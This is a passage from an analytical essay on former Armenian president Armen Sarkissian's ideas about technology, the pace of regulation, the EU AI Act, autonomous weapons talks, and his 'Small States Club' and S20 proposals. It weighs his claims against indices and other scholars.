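Scholars of law and technology call what Sarkissian described the pacing problem, though the idea is much older than the name. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn wrote of a "cultural lag" between inventions and the customs that adjust to them. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma. Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on it for change to be easy. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, who edited a 2011 book on the pacing problem, blamed it partly on the many laws written as if technology stood still, which is close to Sarkissian's "Newtonian" complaint, and partly on legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower.

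Both causes affected the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, six months before the Bologna speech, with stricter rules for riskier uses. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so the member states and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU published the final law in July 2024. Parts of it already apply, and the rest will follow by 2028, seven years after the proposal.

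In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. As Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the rules for eight high-risk areas, including hiring, credit and policing, were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies have until August 2028 for a further group of systems. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and took effect on 2 August 2026.

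To illustrate the effect of such a delay, suppose hypothetically that some measure of AI capability doubles every year. If a rule takes *L* years to go from proposal to application, AI will be 2^*L* times as capable when the rule applies as when it was proposed. Under the original timetable, *L* was about 5.3 years, which gives a factor of roughly 39. The new date raises *L* to 6.6 years and the factor to roughly 98.

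The formula also gives "falling behind" a more exact meaning. If *L* stays the same and technology keeps doubling at the same rate, each new rule is out of date by the same factor as the last one. The factor grows only if technology speeds up or lawmakers slow down. In this case lawmakers deliberately slowed down. Supporters of the package talked about simpler rules and Europe's competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) believes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real", which in her view only bought Brussels time. Technology did move ahead of the 2021 draft, but it did not force anyone to postpone rules that were already law.

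### Thirteen years in Geneva

Diplomats have taken even longer over autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. In November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, decided to discuss them. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

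Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said afterwards that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", much the same point Sarkissian made in Bologna. Max Tegmark, the physicist who calculated how quickly superpositions would vanish in the brain, now campaigns on AI risk. He complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

Armenians had already encountered weapons somewhat like these in the 2020 war, when Azerbaijan used Israeli-made Harop drones. A Harop circles over an area and then dives onto a target, and it can home in on radar signals without an operator. Sarkissian mentioned the war in his Bologna speech, but not the drones.

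The Geneva talks are weaker evidence for his argument than they first appear. They took so long because some of the countries that build these weapons did not want to be bound, even though everyone involved understood the technology well enough. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

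The same convention has moved quickly when its members agreed. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had brought them into general use. A year later they failed to agree on a ban on landmines, so Canada invited willing countries to write a treaty elsewhere. Fourteen months later, 122 countries signed it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Some observers now want a similar route for autonomous weapons, which would produce a treaty faster but without the states whose weapons matter most.

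Two days after the Geneva meeting ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados and asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Tert.am's *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) quotes him as saying that the institutions of global governance "correspond to the reality of the world in 1945". Guterres is making the same claim as Sarkissian's step 4, but he refers to 1945 instead of Newton, which makes the claim easier to check. For example, the permanent members of the Security Council are still the five main victors of the Second World War.

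Guterres's deadline looks optimistic. He had also wanted countries to start negotiating on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the Geneva meeting produced less than that. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, and in September 2026 American technology executives agreed only to a voluntary safety code.

### Which clock to watch

Sarkissian measures institutions against the speed of invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers who study AI's effects on society, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change matters more. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think its effects will take longer because an invention changes little until hospitals, firms and ministries reorganise around it, which they do slowly.

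If this is right, regulators have more time than Sarkissian suggested, and some of the slowness he complained about is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a program sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that waited for independent tests would have been better off.

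The same essay claimed that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. That claim now looks too confident. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), finds that AI is becoming part of the core operations of critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard it. Slow adoption by hospitals and ministries also gives little protection against people who want to do harm, because hackers don't have to go through procurement and an army at war can change its methods in weeks. Sarkissian's warning therefore holds up fairly well for infrastructure and weapons, but less well for medicine and public administration, where somebody usually has to approve a system before it can affect many people.

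Kapoor and colleagues call institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they name drug testing as a place to start. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask which parts of testing could become faster without becoming less safe. Sarkissian also wanted reform. He ended his Bologna speech by declaring that it was "the time to change", but he did not name an institution or say what should replace it.

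## His proposals for governance and small states, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018 Sarkissian has offered governments general advice, tried to build a science town in Armenia, and campaigned for a club of successful small states, which he believes cope with fast change better than large ones. He was less forthcoming in Bologna, where he named no institution to reform.

### Advice to governments

Thornhill (2020), in *Startups can re-invent the post-pandemic world, says Armenian president*, recorded the fullest list of this advice. Sarkissian said governments should help create new jobs instead of reviving dying industries, offer tax incentives to people who invest in start-ups, put public services online, and teach business alongside science and mathematics. The advice on jobs and teaching is closer to a set of aims. A ministry could act on the tax incentives and online services, although he suggested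 no rates or budgets.

He also hoped that online government would make states more democratic, but he did not explain how. *The Theory of Quantum Politics w/ Armen Sarkissian* (2026), a set of Taiwanese slides that also reprints the programme note for one of his talks, describes one possible approach, which is more definite than his own suggestions. In 2015 organisers in Taiwan invited the public to vote on one another's short statements about the taxi company Uber. Software called Pol.is grouped people by how they voted, and the organisers looked for statements that won support in every group. The government drew on these statements for its taxi rules, so connected individuals had a say between elections in a form that officials could use.

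Sarkissian told AGBU that future leaders must understand technology and know how to use it. The evidence for this is mixed. Angela Merkel had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and led Germany for sixteen years, yet German health offices were still sending Covid results by fax in 2020. Mart Laar, the prime minister who took Estonia's cabinet meetings paperless in 2000, was a historian. Lee Kuan Yew, who built modern Singapore, was a lawyer. Leaders can hire people with technical knowledge, so their willingness to listen to those people may matter more than their own expertise.

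His view of planning is less clear. If events are as unpredictable as he says, governments should presumably do less long-range planning, and he told investors in 2020 that politicians could no longer predict much. Yet he ends his 2023 book, *The Small States Club*, by stressing vision and strategic planning. The two positions are compatible if a government settles its aims and keeps revising its methods. Singapore does roughly this. Since the 1990s, its civil servants have written several scenarios for the future at a time and checked policies against each, a practice that is easier to apply than general advice to plan or adapt.

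### ATOM and the Summit of Minds

ATOM was the most concrete project he attempted as president. According to *President Armen Sarkissian about ATOM and StarMus* (Office of the President of Armenia, 2020), he wanted the world's best technology companies to develop AI, machine learning and mathematical modelling in Armenia, alongside local firms and universities. ATOM would be a research centre and "a small town of the future". Sixteen large foreign companies had shown interest, and some had signed memoranda of understanding. His office said it was dealing with companies including IBM, Siemens, Thales, Dassault, Safran and Leonardo.

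Memoranda like these seldom oblige anyone to spend money. Sarkissian later said, according to Armenpress, that a fund for the centre existed and that the heads of 13 states had agreed to bring in major organisations. But nobody seems to have built the town. War with Azerbaijan broke out seven weeks after the August 2020 meeting at which his office gave its list, and he left office sixteen months after that. He had no budget of his own for the project, so he had to persuade companies, foreign leaders and a government that did not answer to him.

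The Armenian government has since started a similar project of its own, called "Academic City". In November 2025 Pashinyan inspected the 275-hectare site on the edge of the capital, where work had begun, according to Yerevan Municipality's *Academic City Armenia Initiative Launched in the Suburbs of Yerevan* (2025).

ATOM survives with a different purpose, as a non-profit that runs invitation-only forums on health and longevity, with Sarkissian's son Vartan as chief executive. UCLA Global's *A global conversation on the future of healthcare* (2026) reports four forums since December 2023, two in Singapore, one in London and one in Los Angeles. The London speakers included the Nobel prize-winning physicist Konstantin Novoselov and the president of Abu Dhabi's AI university, according to Arab News' *Event in London asks whether advanced technology might be key*. ATOM now plans to have partners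 spend a year writing plans for particular fields, starting with endometriosis, menopause, autism and the gut. This programme is narrower than a science town, and a small organisation could plausibly finish it.

The Armenian Summit of Minds was a conference in the resort town of Dilijan for business people, diplomats, scientists and writers. AGBU says it turned Dilijan into "the Davos of the Caucasus once a year". The pandemic delayed the 2020 meeting from May to October, when the country was at war. Sarkissian had also arranged for Starmus, a festival of science and music, to come to Armenia in September 2021, but it took place a year late, after he had resigned. The Summit relied heavily on his personal contacts and seems to have ended with his presidency.

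### The Small States Club

Sarkissian's book is part memoir and part manifesto, and he calls it "not a scholarly book" (quoted in The BEARR Trust's *Book Review*, 2025). He profiles nine countries he considers successful: Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Estonia, Switzerland, Ireland, Botswana and Jordan. He also profiles a tenth, Armenia, which in his view wasted its first three decades of independence. Kranitz (2024), in *A kisállamok mentik meg a világot?*, notes that Sarkissian blames every Armenian government of that period, including his own, and is hardest on Pashinyan's for the 2020 war.

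Sarkissian argues that small states adapt faster mainly out of fear, because a large country can survive years of bad policy while a small one with hostile neighbours may not. He told AGBU that the sea keeps moving by itself, but that a lake with no fresh water coming in becomes a swamp. This explains why small states would want to change, but not what enables them to. Hassan (2025), who was making the case to investors, points to small populations and simpler administrations. Simpler administrations do have less to coordinate. If every pair of government bodies has to agree on how to share data, ten bodies need 45 agreements and fifty need 1,225.

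Estonia is the best example of the methods Sarkissian proposes for small states. He credits its free-market reforms, a tax system that rewards innovation, and its early move to digital government. Since 2001 Estonian agencies have been able to look up one another's records over a shared network, so citizens do not have to keep supplying the same information. In 2017 researchers found a security flaw in the foreign-made chips inside about 760,000 Estonian identity cards. The government suspended the affected certificates and let people update their cards online. The episode supports Sarkissian's argument about agility, and it also shows how much a small digital state depends on foreign technology.

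He admires Singapore for Lee's long-term vision and for making one nation out of several languages and cultures. He told Thornhill that a seventh of its government workforce was working from home before Covid, which made lockdown easier to manage. In the United Arab Emirates, he stresses the role of Sheikh Zayed, who united rival emirates and built a rich economy on that unity. *The Economist*'s review, quoted in *The Economist weighs in on Armenia ex-President’s “small states club” idea* (2024), also mentions the country's quick decisions and clever investments. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, when few governments even had an AI policy.

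It is hard to draw a single lesson from these three states because their political systems differ. Estonia is a democracy that changes its governments often, one party has ruled Singapore since 1959, and the Emirates are a federation of monarchies. Sarkissian told UCLA students that whether a small state is democratic may have little to do with its success, and that a leader's vision matters more than popularity. One student, Chaitanya Kishore, objected that Lee Kuan Yew had restricted the press and denied critics a trial, and that growth is not the only measure of a country.

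Sarkissian's own theory is another reason to doubt Lee as a model. Lee stepped down as prime minister in 1990. Botswana's Seretse Khama died in 1980, King Hussein of Jordan in 1999 and Zayed in 2004. None of them governed people with smartphones. If connected individuals have changed politics as much as Sarkissian believes, no one can learn how to lead now from these men's careers.

Reviewers have mostly complained about the choice of cases. The BEARR Trust, a British charity that works in the former Soviet Union, points out that Sarkissian examines nine of about 150 small states and does not judge them by consistent criteria. He defines a small state as one with up to 15 million people, often but not always poor in resources. Sant (2024), in *[Book Review] The small states club*, finds neither "small" nor "success" well defined, and observes that most UN members would fit within the book's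 size range. Alfred Sant has experience of governing a small state, having been prime minister of Malta from 1996 to 1998.

Kranitz lists three things that Sarkissian thinks every smart small state needs: a strong identity, a national mission with firm leadership, and a clear vision backed by strategic planning. One way to test the list is to look for small states that have all three and still fail. Eritrea, with about 3.5 million people, is arguably one. It has a strong national identity formed during a thirty-year war of independence, a doctrine of self-reliance, and the same leader since 1993, yet it is among the poorest and most repressive countries in the world. Sarkissian would probably reply that Eritrea's vision is a bad one, but that would make "vision" only a name for policies that turned out well.

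Some of his facts also need checking. In *The power of small and smart states*, an undated article for Arab News, Sarkissian says Botswana's income per head is US$6,000, more than Malaysia's. Malaysia's is well over US$10,000.

### Are the top ten all small states?

Sarkissian told AGBU in December 2025, "If you take the innovation index, the first ten states are small states," and said the same was true of the e-government index. The latest editions at the time were the 2025 Global Innovation Index, from the UN's intellectual property agency, and the 2024 UN E-Government Survey. Their top tens were as follows, with approximate populations in millions.

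| Rank | Innovation, 2025 | Population | E-government, 2024 | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switzerland | 9 | Denmark | 6 |
| 2 | Sweden | 11 | Estonia | 1.4 |
| 3 | United States | 340 | Singapore | 6 |
| 4 | South Korea | 52 | South Korea | 52 |
| 5 | Singapore | 6 | Iceland | 0.4 |
| 6 | United Kingdom | 69 | Saudi Arabia | 35 |
| 7 | Finland | 5.6 | United Kingdom | 69 |
| 8 | Netherlands | 18 | Australia | 28 |
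| 9 | Denmark | 6 | Finland | 5.6 |
| 10 | China | 1,400 | Netherlands | 18 |

The claim is false for both lists. Under his limit of 15 million people, five of the ten countries on each list are small, or six if the Netherlands counts. The innovation list includes the United States and China. He was more accurate in the Arab News article, where he said that small states filled eight of the top ten places on Bloomberg's index. That was true of Bloomberg's 2021 ranking if the Netherlands counts as small.

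Five out of ten is slightly fewer small countries than chance would put in the e-government list. About 120 of the UN's 193 members have fewer than 15 million people, so ten members picked at random would include about six. The comparison is rougher for the innovation index, which leaves out many of the tiniest countries. The main thing the top-ranked countries have in common is wealth. In Sarkissian's favour, the rankings show that being small does not stop a rich, well-run country from reaching the top, but it does not seem to help either.

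### The S20

In a Times Radio interview quoted on Hurst's page for *The Small States Club*, Sarkissian said twenty small states would join the club "because they were successful", not because they shared a region or a religion. In the Arab News article, he calls the group the "S20" and says it would arbitrate conflicts, share lessons and restrain large powers. Possible members range "from Singapore to Switzerland and Botswana to Arab states".

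Sarkissian's S20, a proposed club of small states, does not exist yet. In June 2020 he told Thornhill that he would launch it "officially soon" and had discussed it with leaders in Qatar, Abu Dhabi, Singapore, Montenegro and Rwanda. That August he raised it with Singapore's president, according to Armenpress' *Singapore's President interested in Sarkissian's idea of small states club*. More than five years later, AGBU described the S20 as something he was still working to create. The BEARR Trust wanted to know the entry rules and benefits, and how the leaders he approached had reacted, none of which he explains in the book.

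Sarkissian blames large states, which he says are suspicious of any new body that might weaken them, but he doesn't name any. A simpler explanation is that small states already have the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group that Singapore founded in 1992 for countries with fewer than 10 million people. Pillai (2023) puts its membership at 108. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda, two of the countries Sarkissian had consulted, launched a guide to AI policy for small states through the forum. The S20 could be more selective and so perhaps quicker to act, but somebody would have to decide which states count as successful and what happens when a member no longer does.

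He also expects small states to favour peace, since war harms them more. He allows for exceptions, and several are on his own list. The Emirates joined a blockade of Qatar in 2017 that lasted more than three years. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha, the Qatari capital, while Qatar was mediating between the two sides. *The Economist* had warned that such a varied club "could easily become cacophonous", which now seems too mild. Qatar's mediation is still the best evidence for Sarkissian's case, because a small country did a job that larger ones could not do alone.

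### Small states and computing power

At the House of Lords in March 2025, Sarkissian said that technology had let small states become world leaders in fields once beyond them, including space exploration and AI (Thorne, 2025, *Dr Armen Sarkissian talk*). The obvious objection is that training one of the most advanced "frontier" models costs the same however many citizens a country has. A single US$1 billion training run works out at about US$3 for each American and US$730 for each Estonian. Computing power is correspondingly concentrated. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it could count, and China about 15%.

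Sarkissian has a reasonable reply, although he puts it in terms of power rather than cost. By "smart power" he means hard and soft power combined with the intelligent use of technology such as AI. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom he cites on hard and soft power, had been writing about "smart power" for years, so the technology is Sarkissian's addition. A country does not have to invent a technology to profit from it. Few of the countries that electrified had invented the generator. A country as small as Estonia, with 1.4 million people, can try AI in schools nationwide within a single school year. In September 2025 it began giving some 20,000 secondary-school students AI tools and training their teachers to use them.

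His favourite example from space, the Emirates' mission to Mars, shows how far such a strategy can go. He writes that the country put a "rover" into orbit around the planet in 2021, but the spacecraft was an orbiter. Emirati engineers built it with the University of Colorado, and a Japanese rocket launched it. The Emirates reached Mars by choosing good partners and paying them, and they are now taking much the same approach to AI data centres full of American chips.

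The weakness of the strategy is that partners can change their minds. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted eighteen close allies and partners, but Ireland was the only one of the nine successful states in Sarkissian's book among them. Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and Estonia all faced limits, regardless of their innovation rankings. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but the rule had already shown how much the smart states depended on Washington. Armenia is in the same position. The US$500 million data centre that the American company Firebird announced for the country in 2025 needed a US export licence for its Nvidia chips.

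Sarkissian's argument is strongest for schools, hospitals and tax offices, where small states can gain a good deal by using AI well. They have far less say over who gets the best models and on what terms. Access to those models is arguably the most useful issue for an S20 to work on, though Sarkissian has talked about the club mainly as a peacemaker. His nine states have only about 60 million people between them, but their combined economic output is close to Britain's, enough to make them a customer worth keeping if they negotiated together.

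### Drones, and a meeting in Scotland

In Fox LA's *Former Armenian President Armen Sarkissian says nations must adapt*, Sarkissian asked who would win a future war, a country with a million soldiers or one with "a million drones run by artificial intelligence". The interview is undated, but he gave it while visiting Los Angeles for the ATOM forum at UCLA, held in late February 2026.

His tone was very different from 2020, when he saw no reason to fear AI, but he still concluded that countries should keep up with the technology, not that anyone should restrict it. Drones can help a small country make up for a shortage of soldiers, though its rivals can buy them too. He told the UCLA students that Armenia won its first war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in the 1990s, partly through "better equipment, better technology, better organization". Azerbaijan, which used drones to defeat Armenia in 2020,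 is also a small state by his definition, with about 10 million people, but it had oil money. A large country could have both a million soldiers and a million drones.

King Charles, a friend of Sarkissian's, gathered technology leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026 to discuss control over AI. Beforehand, Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, reported that about 30 people would attend and that the King intended to listen rather than give his views. At the meeting, however, he warned his guests of existential dangers. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that AI with general human abilities was a few years away. Nobody made any commitments, according to Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

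Sarkissian attended a discussion on AI development at King Charles's invitation, as the Armenian newspaper Aravot reported in *ՀՀ 4-րդ նախագահը ՄԹ թագավորի հրավերով մասնակցել է ԱԲ զարգացմանը նվիրված քննարկման* (2026). Like the King, Sarkissian had been a head of state who could invite almost anyone but had little power to give orders. On 4 December, Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication of a new set of AI principles, and this time the prime minister, who can propose laws, also attended. Geo News covered the event in *King Charles, Andy Burnham integrate AI with Buckingham Palace* (2026).
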